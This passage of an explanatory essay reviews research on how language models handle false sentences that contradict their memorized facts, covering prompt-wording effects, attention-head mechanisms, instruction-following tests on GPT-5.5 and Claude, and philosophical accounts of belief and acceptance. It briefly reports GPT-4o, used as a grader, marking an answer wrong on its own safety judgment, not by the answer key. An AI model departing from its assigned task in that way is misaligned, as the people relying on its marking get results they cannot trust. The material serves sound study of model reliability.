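Further training also changed how often the models gave memorized answers, but the direction varied. Developers usually train a base model again to follow instructions or to reason before answering. On capitals, this lowered the share of memorized answers in Qwen3 by 10 percentage points on average. In Ministral-3, the share rose by 41 points in the instruction-following versions and fell by 14 in the reasoning versions. Some single comparisons showed larger changes. On book authors, the share fell by 60 points in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and rose by 62 in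 its Ministral-3 Instruct counterpart. Further training probably changed how the models use a sentence placed before a question, rather than teaching them much about who wrote which book.

### Five ways to ask

Fouilhé and colleagues then kept the false sentence and changed only the words after it. Besides the question-and-answer form, they tried a bare continuation ("The capital of Poland is"), a possessive ("Poland's capital is"), and versions beginning "I learned that" and "Of course".

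Qwen3-14B favored the memorized capital in 0 percent of cases in the question-and-answer form, 71 percent with the bare continuation, and 95 percent after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2 to 95 percent. The largest swings were above 80 points in some Ministral-3 models and reached 90 in Pythia-12B, while the GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16. (The paper's abstract puts the maximum at 80 points and its main text at 95. The lower figure matches an earlier test on Pythia alone, so the abstract may simply be out of date.)

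Some of these words carry information, so the 95-point swing may be a less serious failure of the test than it looks. A writer who begins "Of course, the capital of Poland is" is about to state something everybody knows, perhaps to correct the sentence before. A question placed after a short text looks like a reading exercise, where the expected answer is the one in the text. Even the models with further training received these prompts as raw text, without the usual markers of a conversation, so they were in effect continuing a document. A good guess about how the document continues *should* depend on such clues.

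The clues are only reasons for giving an answer, though, and aren't evidence about which city is the capital of Poland. So neither the 0 percent nor the 95 percent can be read as a measure of what Qwen3-14B believes, which is a problem for any experiment that uses only one form of question. The swing between them also doesn't show that the model's beliefs about Poland are unstable.

The effect of the possessive is harder to justify, because "Poland's capital is" and "The capital of Poland is" mean the same thing. In the Pythia models, the possessive strongly favored the memorized capital when it came right after the false sentence, but favored the false capital when 128 tokens of unrelated text separated the two.

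One possible reason is that the possessive no longer repeats the false sentence word for word, which makes copying harder. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found something similar in GPT-2. When a false sentence and the sentence to complete had the same structure, the model gave the true word 4 percent of the time. Recasting the false sentence as "Consider" followed by the subject, and then "It" followed by the claim, raised this to 22 percent, although the evidence was equally good in both forms.

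### Plant cells

The clearest failures came from adding irrelevant text. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cell biology, which mentioned no country or city, between the false sentence and the question. With 128 tokens of this text, Pythia-2.8B followed the false sentence 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent.

The paragraph's position also mattered. When it came *before* the false sentence, the same model followed the sentence only 41 percent of the time. If the model simply favored whatever it read last, it would have followed the sentence more often in this order, because the sentence was right next to the question.

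The biology paragraph had different effects on other models. It raised following by 18 points in Qwen3-1.7B, but lowered it by 28 in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A jumbled document is arguably a slight sign of a careless author, which would justify trusting the sentence a little less, but not more. It is hard to think of anything the paragraph might indicate that would justify both effects in two models of the same family.

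Fouilhé and colleagues also changed "is London" to "is not London" and again compared the probabilities of the two cities. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Pythia models favored the false capital.

| Pythia model | "is London" | "is not London" | "is London", then biology | "is not London", then biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 | 97 | 93 | 94 |
| 1.4B | 47 | 27 | 95 | 83 |
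| 2.8B | 29 | 9 | 93 | 64 |
| 12B | 51 | 9 | 62 | 26 |

The smallest model made no use of the word "not". The larger ones did, so there was a real improvement with size. But when a denial was followed by text about plant biology, the 2.8-billion-weight model gave more than twice as many false capitals as it did after a plain assertion. Being told that London is *not* the capital is a reason against answering London, but here it worked as a reason for that answer. The models of Chen and colleagues also overlooked negated verbs, so the mistake is not unique to Pythia.

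Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models dropped their learned answer in more than 60 percent of cases when given any context, relevant or not. His example puts a passage about medieval poetry before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*.

It is uncertain how far this extends to the models most people use. Fouilhé and colleagues needed access to the models' probabilities, so they tested only openly available models with up to 32 billion weights. They also limited answers to ten tokens, which gave the reasoning models no chance to reason. A model that can write "the paragraph about chloroplasts is irrelevant" before answering might do much better.

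### Copying and recall inside the model

A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), where researchers think much of the model's factual knowledge is stored. The outputs of these parts add up to a score for each possible next word, so Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each head added to the scores for Warsaw and London.

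In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, one attention head out of 384 pushed the model strongly toward the memorized capital. Multiplying that head's output by -0.7 raised the model's London answers from 26 to 86 percent and reduced its Warsaw answers from 43 to 4 percent. The country's frequency in the training data then no longer affected the answers. Strengthening the head raised memorized answers only to 50 percent.

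This head seems to be about geography rather than something like trust in memory. The words it promotes most are largely place names, and the same adjustment failed on a mixed set of facts about companies, people and dates.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, extended this work to whole groups of heads by identifying "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers of eight models and switching off one group or the other. Switching off context heads raised the use of memorized capitals from 50 to 94 percent on average, and switching off memory heads raised the use of the false capitals from 50 to 89 percent.

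Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that this division of labor is much less tidy. They ranked the heads of a small Gemma model by how strongly they affected the answer when a single false sentence contradicted memory, and then replaced the sentence with a coherent false passage. Two of the top four heads reversed their roles, so a head's effect depends on the input it receives from earlier layers. Switching off one of these two heads raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

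Li and colleagues also found that the model retains the memorized answer even when it almost never gives it. When prompts included false passages, the Gemma model gave the true answer 0.2 percent of the time, averaged over six subjects. They then ran the model twice on each prompt, recording the outputs of a few reliable attention heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of those outputs in the second. With this change, the model gave the true answer 73 percent of the time, close to the 78 percent it achieved without a false passage.

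To explain why conflicts arise, they analyze a network with only two layers that has learned two tasks. One is recall, in which a subject such as "Poland" calls up a stored answer. The other is copying, in which the network repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. A prompt like Yu's sets off both. The network copies if

e^a × c > e^b × r

and otherwise recalls. Here a is the attention it pays to the word it could copy and c is how strongly it then outputs that word, while b is the attention it pays to the subject and r is how strongly it outputs the stored fact. With a = 2, c = 1, b = 1.5 and r = 1.5, the left side is 7.4 and the right side 6.7, so the network answers London. If more training on Polish geography had raised r to 2, the right side would be 9.0 and the answer Warsaw. (The numbers are invented.) This matches Yu's frequency effect, and it involves nothing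 that anyone would call an assessment of evidence.

Other findings make the process look even less like judgment. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and found that the heads favoring the true answer worked mainly by lowering the score of the false word. These heads apparently suppress copying whether the first sentence is true or false. When Campregher and colleagues put the *true* word in that sentence and strengthened the same heads, GPT-2's correct answers fell below 70 percent.

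Whether a model follows a document can also depend on how early it identifies the subject of the question. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models that accept images a false text about a building, then either named the building in the question or showed a photograph of it. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized country 2 percent of the time with the name and 83 percent with the photograph. Their experiments suggest that when the name appears, the early layers connect it with the false text and suppress recall. The model takes more layers to identify a photograph, and by then recall has already happened.

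Paraselli and colleagues kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the fact, so doubt about whether the photograph showed the building in the text could justify only a much smaller gap than 81 points. On the same question, the gap nearly disappeared in Gemma-3-27B but was still 20 points in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Letting the models write out their reasoning had little effect.

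### Whether competition can amount to weighing

These results suggest an argument that would make most of the behavioral experiments irrelevant. When a model reads that London is the capital of Poland, a copying process and a recall process each promote an answer, and the stronger process determines the output. Their strengths depend on training frequency, sentence structure and how early the model identifies the subject. Neither process represents the sentence as a reason or evaluates whether it is likely to be true. So the model hasn't weighed reasons, even when it gives the answer that a reasonable person would give.

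One objection is that the same argument would show that people don't weigh evidence either. Human judgment also depends on cells that excite and inhibit one another, and no single neuron considers whether a friend from Montana is reliable. Describing the parts doesn't settle what the whole is doing. In logarithmic form, the inequality above also resembles Bayes' rule. The network copies if a + ln c exceeds b + ln r, and a Bayesian reader accepts London if the logarithm of the likelihood ratio exceeds the logarithm of the prior odds for Warsaw. If the copying side grew with the reliability of the source, and the recall side with the support for the memory, the competition between them would itself be a weighing of evidence.

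Some research suggests that internal processes can add up evidence in this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how a language model's tendency to continue a pattern changes as the prompt includes more examples of it. The tendency follows an S-shaped curve, as it would if each example added to the log-odds, with later ones adding less. Directly altering the model's internal activity shifts the curve, so that fewer examples have the same effect. Examples of a pattern are very different from reports about the world, but the result shows that the same process can be described both mechanically and in terms of evidence.

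I think the reply succeeds against the general argument only if the strengths vary with the evidence, which is a demanding condition. In the two-layer network they don't, because training fixes them, so text from an atlas would have the same effect as text from a prankster. Full-sized models are more flexible. Li and colleagues expect the strengths to vary from prompt to prompt, and the heads that change roles are an example. Their finding undermines the picture of a fixed tug-of-war on which the argument relies, but it doesn't show that the strengths vary with the evidence, because a head that responds to the form of a text needn't be responding to its reliability.

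*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports a single direction in models' internal activity whose value depends on whether the model is to follow the context or its prior knowledge. An experimenter could keep the instructions fixed, vary only the stated accuracy of the source, and see whether that value changes.

McHugh's account requires the same mechanism to operate in the actual and the altered case, so we have to decide what counts as the mechanism. If it were a particular head, Li's results would mean that a longer passage uses a different mechanism, and we couldn't conclude anything about responsiveness by comparing the two cases. It makes more sense to count the whole process that determines the answer, just as we don't ask whether a person used the same neurons both times. By that standard, the Pythia models respond to some things that matter, such as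 how well established a capital is and, in the larger models, the word "not", but they also respond strongly to an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells.

Knowing the mechanism still helps show where good behavior is likely to fail. Suppressing copies improves accuracy when most sentences that contradict the model's memory are false, but the same attention heads will suppress a correction just as strongly.

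## Telling a model which source to use: belief or compliance

In the experiments on capital cities, models had to guess whether to give the real capital or the one in the false sentence. In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata removed that ambiguity by telling five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which source to use. This instruction changed their answers more than anything else he varied. That casts doubt on whether the answers in other experiments express what the models believe, if they believe anything.

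### One false sentence in several prompts

Jeripity Venkata drew 450 questions from PopQA, the collection that Xie and colleagues used, and sorted them into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question he picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it in a single sentence. One of the obscure questions is who directed the film *Supercock*. Gus Trikonis directed it, but the sentence names David Nutter.

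In the simplest setting, the false sentence came right before the question. In another, the prompt first reminded the model of the answer it had given without a document ("You said ..."). He also built conversations in which the model's earlier answer appeared as its own reply, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees" and gave the false sentence. For 100 of the questions, he added explicit instructions. When he told the models to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer every time. The table shows the percentage of false answers in the other settings.

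| Model | Sentence alone | After "You said ..." | After its own answer in a conversation | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the bare sentence nearly every time, however famous the subject. Familiarity mattered only when their own answer was already in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence for 94.6 percent of the obscure questions and 71.0 percent of the famous ones, and Claude's rates were almost the same. This resembles the confidence gradient in ClashEval, but here the gradient depended on the form of the prompt.

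Having already stated an answer is no evidence that it is true. GPT-5.5 had the same information about the film in both settings, so if it was reporting a belief both times, the belief changed for no good reason. Perhaps writing the answer first gives the memorized answer more influence, as seemed to happen with the photographs in Paraselli's experiments. But Jeripity Venkata writes that only the conversation structure changed, when the phrase "New source disagrees" also appears only in the conversations, where the study tests commitment. The phrase points out the conflict and presents the sentence as one source's opinion, which might prompt a model to consider which answer is right. Adding it to the bare sentence would show how much of the drop it explains.

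Many of the models' original answers were also wrong. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 52 percent, so the false sentence often contradicted an answer that was already wrong. After a "You said" reminder, Llama followed the false sentence less often on questions it had originally answered correctly (56.6 percent) than on the others (83.0 percent). The other four models showed little difference.

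Some of the randomly chosen answers were absurd. In one sentence, the father of the American politician Rand Paul was Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008, to the director John Farrow, who had died decades earlier. Llama did not follow these or several dozen other sentences when they appeared alone. Claude followed all but about four of the 450, so it must have followed nearly all of those that Llama did not.

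Claude probably treated the prompt as a reading exercise rather than changing its belief. If it started with a credence of 0.95 in its memorized answer and 0.001 in the name in the sentence, the sentence would need a likelihood ratio of 950 to make the two equally credible. That is five times the ratio of the film database in the earlier example, and the sentence has no source.

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, did the study alone, and there is no sign of peer review. He promises to release the models' responses only on publication. Besides the mistake about Longpre's 47 percent, the paper's discussion gives 94.6 percent as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but that is its rate for obscure ones. The paper also cites "Augenstein et al." under the preprint number of Xie and colleagues' study. If these are the same paper, one of the four contradictions in the literature that he sets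 out to resolve is between two parts of that paper.

### What "use your own knowledge" changed

The drop under the last instruction is so large that these faults hardly weaken the finding. Gemini's result is the most striking, because Gemini had followed the sentence at least 96 percent of the time in every other setting. It evidently could disregard the sentence, but did so only when asked.

The instruction named a source and also warned that the document "may contain errors". This warning is undercutting evidence, which should lower a reader's trust in the sentence even if nobody says which source to use. The prompt therefore combined a reason for belief with an order, and we can't tell from the results which of them affected the models' answers. A version with only the warning would help separate the two effects.

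The percentages also leave out answers that matched neither the false sentence nor the memorized answer. Judging from the separate rates Jeripity Venkata reports for obscure, middling and famous questions, Claude gave the sentence's answer about 5 times in 100, its memorized answer about 61 times, and something else about 34 times. For Gemini the counts are about 6, 45 and 49. The paper's figure of 92.4 percent for Claude's memorized answers therefore applies to only about two-thirds of its responses. The rest may be refusals, other names, or correct answers that the scoring missed, since it can overlook short surnames.

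Even under this instruction, the models followed the sentence more often for obscure subjects than for famous ones. Counting every response, Llama followed it 55.9 percent of the time for obscure subjects and 27.3 percent for famous ones, and DeepSeek did so 76.5 and 39.4 percent of the time. This may only mean that a model with nothing stored about a film uses the sentence when asked for its own knowledge.

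### When models don't fully obey

Instructions don't always work this well. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models with longer passages and a wider range of tasks. The researchers first identified each model's memorized answers, keeping an answer only if the model gave it under every phrasing of the question and rejected the alternative. For example, a model might answer that a boulder ejected by an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible opposing passage attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. In most tasks, the model wrote an explanation and then chose among four answers.

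GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six models, was influenced by both sources even when told to use only one. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it gave its memorized answer 89.2 percent of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 percent if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When told to rely only on the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with the implausible passage than with the agreeing one. Conflict made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the scores but not the general pattern.

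These lapses may be better evidence about belief than obedience is. Someone who reads a good article about Phobos and then has to answer from her own knowledge might sincerely give the article's answer, because she now believes it. In this experiment she might even be right, since the plausible answers came from collections in which both answers have real support. An article about a dance party wouldn't have changed her mind. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 55.5 points with plausible passages and 17.4 with implausible ones, as one would expect if the passages had changed its beliefs. But the difference could also arise because a plausible wrong answer is harder to rule out in a list of four.

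Sun and colleagues also added a written explanation of the disagreement to some plausible passages. This helped the models when they had to rely on the passage and hurt them when they had to rely on memory. Repeating the passage to reach the same length helped at least as much on the first task but hurt less on the second. Unlike a second copy, an explanation gives a reader something new to weigh, so this is modest evidence that the models respond to reasons. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models gave a repeated table far too much weight.

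Memorized knowledge also affected how GPT-4o marked answers. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the answer key was simply "Yes". The answer being marked was that you usually can, with sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the answer with the key. On a set of 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human marker was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

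### Belief and acceptance

A candidate in a reading test may know that Gus Trikonis directed *Supercock*. If the passage names David Nutter and the question begins "According to the passage", she will still write "David Nutter", and nobody would call her gullible. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) offers terms for describing her case. To believe something, in Cohen's sense, is to be disposed to feel it true when the matter comes up. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not one feels it true. Acceptance is voluntary and all or nothing, whereas belief comes in degrees and can't simply be chosen. Cohen asks which of the two a jury's verdict should declare and which one people's assertions express.

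Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. A defense lawyer might build her case on the claim that her client was at home on the night of a theft, but not rely on that claim when deciding whether to lend him her car. Bratman distinguishes this attitude from mere supposition or pretense. The lawyer uses her client's story to make real decisions, such as which witnesses to call.

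A model that answers "David Nutter" when told to use only the document is in the candidate's position. Even without an explicit instruction, a sentence placed before a question may work as an instruction to use it, since developers train these models to do what users seem to want. This is the main objection to treating the context-following rate as a measure of belief. A model that follows 99 percent of false sentences may be accepting them only for the task, in which case it is no more gullible than the candidate.

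The objection applies equally to resistance. When Claude answers "Gus Trikonis" after being told to use its own knowledge, it may again be doing what the user asked. A person who has changed her mind about a film can still report what she used to think. The change from 100 percent to 7.6 percent shows that Claude can distinguish the two answers and give whichever one the user requests. Claude would need that ability to weigh them against each other, but the change doesn't show that it does so.

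Behavior alone can't easily separate acceptance from belief. According to Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, someone who believes a claim tends to say yes when asked if it is true, feel that it is so, believe what she thinks follows from it, use it as a premise, be surprised if it turns out false, and act on it. Alston thinks acceptance brings nearly all the same tendencies but not the feeling. This is a problem for research on language models, because experimenters can't observe whether a model has such a feeling.

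Unlike belief, acceptance can also start and stop on request, and it can be present in one context but not in another. An experimenter can look for both differences. By both criteria, the answers the models gave when told to use only the document look like acceptance.

Calling this acceptance may attribute too much to the models. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance is distinct from belief but depends on it. The lawyer can adopt her client's story only because she believes that he told it and that she is in court. If a model accepts a sentence for a task, it presumably needs something like beliefs about the task and about what the sentence means. Someone who denies that models have any beliefs should therefore describe their behavior as compliance without any attitude to the claim.

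### Credence as readiness to say yes

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. The difficulty is that a model assigns probabilities to words, whereas a credence attaches to a whole claim. Their solution, the Minimal Assent Connection, is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and look at how probable a yes is. Let as(p) be the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and ds(p) the total for all the ways of saying no. The model's credence in p is

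cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Suppose someone asks a model whether David Nutter directed *Supercock*. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, other forms of assent such as "indeed" 0.06, "no" 0.50, other forms of dissent 0.04, and evasive replies the remaining 0.10. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence is 0.36 / 0.90, or 0.40. Counting only the word "yes" would give 0.30, which is too low because synonyms and evasions would then count as doubt. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure that". These phrases describe the model's confidence, and a researcher may want to compare such descriptions with the credence itself.

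This definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. The same model might have a credence of 0.70 that Nutter did *not* direct the film, and the two credences would add up to 1.10 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from accuracy to show what is wrong with incoherent credences. They score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better.

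| Credence that Nutter directed it | Credence that he didn't | Score if he did | Score if he didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |

The credences in the lower row add up to 1, and they score better no matter who directed the film. Any incoherent set of credences can be improved in a similar way, so anything that aims at the truth ought to have coherent credences.

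Hofweber and colleagues think that some language models aim at the truth. They start from the idea that beliefs are correct only if they are true. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, while imagining yourself as the head chef of a French restaurant is not. If a model has learned only to predict text, its internal states function correctly when they predict the text well, including its errors and contradictions. Developers often also train models on human ratings that reward truthful answers, and a state that represents the world falsely then fails at part of its function. Perception through a camera, or training text that someone has selected for its truth, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what the raters believe to be true, and leave open how close a connection to truth is necessary.

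On this argument, models like GPT-5.5 may well have beliefs, and those beliefs ought to be coherent. But the measure covers only what the authors call revealed belief. It fails for a model that can lie, since the model may say no to a claim it believes. Acceptance causes the same problem without any dishonesty. The formula uses the bare question, but measuring how a document changed the model's credence requires putting the document in the prompt. A model told to use only the document would probably say yes to Nutter every time, and say no if told to use its own knowledge. The formula would then give two very different credences in the same claim, with no way to tell which is the model's belief.

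### Belief without evidence

Hofweber and colleagues do not think Bayes' rule yet applies to how language models change their beliefs, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. The changes they discuss are ones developers impose through further training or direct edits to the weights, not ones the model makes in response to reasons. In a companion experiment, they trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, but current methods of updating a model's beliefs fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do.

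This position is vulnerable if belief requires a capacity for rational updating, as Helton and Flores hold. If nothing counts as evidence for a model, it has nothing to update on, so its internal states would not be beliefs, no matter how coherent they were or what its developers had rewarded. A sceptic can therefore accept what Hofweber and colleagues say about evidence and use it to deny that models believe anything.

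The most promising answer is to count documents as evidence. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from one another through communication. For a model, processing a web page is much closer to hearing someone's report than to having its weights edited. The drawback is that, on Helton's and Flores's views, whether models have beliefs then depends on how they can respond to documents.

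Other philosophers require less for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief if attributing it captures a pattern in the system's behavior that would otherwise be hard to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, testing whether a single underlying state of belief predicts a model's different outputs. Early models did not always behave as if they had such a state, but the most capable models were coherent enough that attributing one predicted their behavior well.

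Much of Claude's behavior in Jeripity Venkata's tests fits a simple description of this kind: Claude believes that Trikonis directed the film and gives whatever sort of answer the user seems to want. DeepSeek is harder to describe. When it kept giving the false answer after being told to use its own knowledge, it may have changed its belief or followed the instruction badly, and both descriptions predict the same answer. Dennett accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which of two equally good descriptions is correct. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* grants that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

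### Fixing the goal

Better experiments could at least rule out some of the reasons other than belief for giving an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that a belief typically leads to an assertion when conditions favor sincerity. For a person, those conditions might be a private conversation with nothing to gain by lying. For a model, an experimenter could say that only the true answer counts, and that the model may use the document or ignore it. Lai and Huang took a step in this direction by asking for the answer a model believed correct.

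A model that follows an instruction to give the true answer is also complying with a request, but a different kind of request. Someone can report a passage's claims about a film without having an opinion about it. To give the true answer, she has to give the one she thinks is true. If a model has anything that functions as belief, this instruction should make the model use it.

The experimenter would then vary the reliability of the source under each instruction. In the earlier example, a model starts with a credence of 0.01 that Orson Welles directed *The Third Man* and reads a source that names him. If it chose its answers at random in proportion to its credences, it should answer "Welles" at these rates, in percent:

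| Instruction | Database that is right 95% of the time | Trivia page that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the document | 100 | 100 |
| Give the answer you would have given before reading it | 1 | 1 |
| Give the true answer | 66 | 13 |

The source's reliability should matter only in the bottom row. If a model produced this pattern, we could say it distinguishes what the user wants it to report from what the evidence supports. If it followed both sources equally often in every row, its answers to the request for truth would look like compliance too. Jeripity Venkata compared two instructions, and Guo and colleagues varied the source's accuracy. Neither study did both, though combining them would not be difficult.

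Bets would provide more detail. The experimenter could ask for a probability q that Welles directed the film, with a penalty of (1 - q)² if he did and q² if he didn't. A model with a credence of 0.66 should expect a penalty of 0.66(1 - q)² + 0.34q². It would minimize this, at about 0.22, by stating its actual credence. Stating 1 because the document says so would raise the expected penalty to 0.34. But a penalty that exists only in the prompt may not affect a model's answers as intended, and could even distort them, as scoring without feedback seemed to do in the urn game of Arnold and colleagues. A researcher could give the penalty real consequences by training a model on it first.

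Checking whether a claim outlasts the task would also help. After the quiz, the researcher could ask the same model to catalog Carol Reed's films for an archive. The lawyer drops her client's story when she leaves court, but a real change of belief about *The Third Man* should affect the catalog. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, uses a similar method. Identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes, so the benchmark checks whether the model's answers stay consistent across several related questions. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

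To use that method here, a researcher would have to ask the related questions outside the task, because someone who accepts a premise for a task also accepts its consequences while the task lasts. The document would also have to stay in the context without the model treating it as a continuing instruction, and just telling the model that the quiz has ended might not ensure that.

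## Facts that change, and the conclusions that depend on them

Most of the questions so far have permanent answers. Carol Reed will always be the director of *The Third Man*, but a model's memory of who holds a public office becomes less reliable every year after its training data ends. A recent document ought therefore to overturn that memory more easily than a memory of who wrote a novel.

Suppose one officeholder in five leaves each year, and a model's training data ended two years ago. Even if the model was certain then who held an office, its credence that the same person holds it now should be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If there are ten equally likely successors, its credence in each should be 0.036. A novel's author doesn't change, so the model's credence in the author it remembers can stay at 0.99, with 0.001 for each of ten other writers. Suppose a source as good as the film database, with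 a likelihood ratio of 190, then contradicts both memories by listing one of the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the model's credence should rise to about 0.88 for the listed successor but only about 0.16 for the listed writer.

A model that resisted the report about the office more than the report about the novel would therefore be responding in the wrong direction. General caution couldn't explain the difference, since it would increase resistance to both reports.

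However, documents about changeable facts also go out of date. Suppose a fifth of web pages about an office still name the previous holder. The model has memorized that A holds the office, and an undated page names A's predecessor, B. The chance that the page names B is about 0.76 if B is back in office and 0.19 if A is still there, so the likelihood ratio is about 4 instead of 190. A model can have good reason to resist a page about a changeable fact if nothing shows that the page is newer than what the model memorized.

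### Facts that editors keep changing

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of fact. Static facts had no recorded edits on Wikidata, and temporal facts had between two and 23. Disputable facts came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where one editor had changed words and another had changed them back. Each of the 5,689 questions came with two passages that gave different answers. For static and temporal facts, one passage was ordinary Wikipedia text and the other was the same text with a similar name swapped in.

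To measure inconsistency within a model's memory, they used semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to a question, had a separate program group the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated

SE = -(1/V) × [log p(g₁) + ... + log p(g_V)]

Here V is the number of groups and p(g) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group g. A model that always gave one answer in the same words would score 0, and one that split its probability evenly between two fixed answers would score 0.69. To measure persuasion, they compared the answers sampled with and without a passage, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This score measures how much a passage changed the model's answers, but not whether they moved toward the passage's answer.

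They also counted how often a model switched to the passage's answer and how often it repeated its earlier, different answer. The three models each have about 7 billion weights. The figures are percentages of all cases.

| Model | Switched, static | Switched, temporal | Switched, disputable | Repeated, static | Repeated, temporal | Repeated, disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
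| Mistral | 70.5 | 51.6 | 62.5 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2 | 61.5 | 44.8 | 59.5 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

All three models switched most often on static facts and least often on temporal ones. Among Llama-2's temporal facts, the number of edits correlated at -0.27 with the persuasion score. The correlation was only 0.10 for the subject's popularity, which made models more resistant in other experiments, and almost zero for semantic entropy. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that facts that change regularly are the hardest to update with a document, which would be the reverse of what should happen in the officeholder example.

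But "resist" overstates what happened. Llama-2 failed to give the passage's answer 15 percent of the time for static facts and 34 percent for temporal ones, but repeats of its earlier answer account for only 3 points of that 19-point gap. In Mistral and Qwen2, repeats account for less than 2 points. Most of the additional failures were answers that matched neither the passage nor the model's earlier answer, though some may have been the earlier answer in different words, depending on how strictly the researchers compared them. A model that gives a third answer isn't holding on to a memory and may have had trouble finding the answer in the text.

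The models also had little correct memory to retain, since without a passage they answered only 7 to 13 percent of the static and temporal questions correctly. Before seeing the passages, Llama-2 assigned lower probability to their answers for temporal and disputable questions than for static ones. Marjanović and colleagues take this as a sign that such facts need more effort to update. But a Bayesian reader would also be slower to adopt an answer that seemed less likely from the start.

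It is also unclear whether the models' memories were less consistent about changing facts. Without a passage, average semantic entropy was slightly higher for temporal facts than for static ones in Mistral and Qwen2, but slightly lower in Llama-2. The scores are also strangely large, between 10 and 19. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 17 means a typical group of answers had a probability of about 1 in 24 million. Any particular long sentence is that improbable, so the scores may partly reflect the length of the answers.

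The number of edits is also an imperfect measure of change, since people sometimes edit a database to correct mistakes. Swapping the names may have left traces of the original answer, as it did in Longpre's passages. A statistical model combining several of the predictors explained only about 14 percent of the variation in whether Llama-2 switched or repeated its answer.

Isabelle Augenstein, one of the researchers, returned to these results in a lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025). She still calls the finding counterintuitive and describes changeability as the most consistent sign that a passage will fail to persuade a model. But she also reports later work by her group that used claims and documents from the real web. In that work, models rejected documents less often than in experiments with artificial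 ones, and they made more use of documents published after the claim. That preference for newer documents is closer to what the arithmetic above supports, although later documents may also be better because their writers had seen the claim and investigated it.

### Birthplaces and baseball teams

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids several of these problems by using facts known to have changed. The experiment used 2,380 facts from Wikidata with a recorded change in 2025, such as a player joining a new team or a politician taking office, and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces and native languages. For example, the baseball player Juan Soto joined the New York Mets, but his birthplace will always be Santo Domingo.

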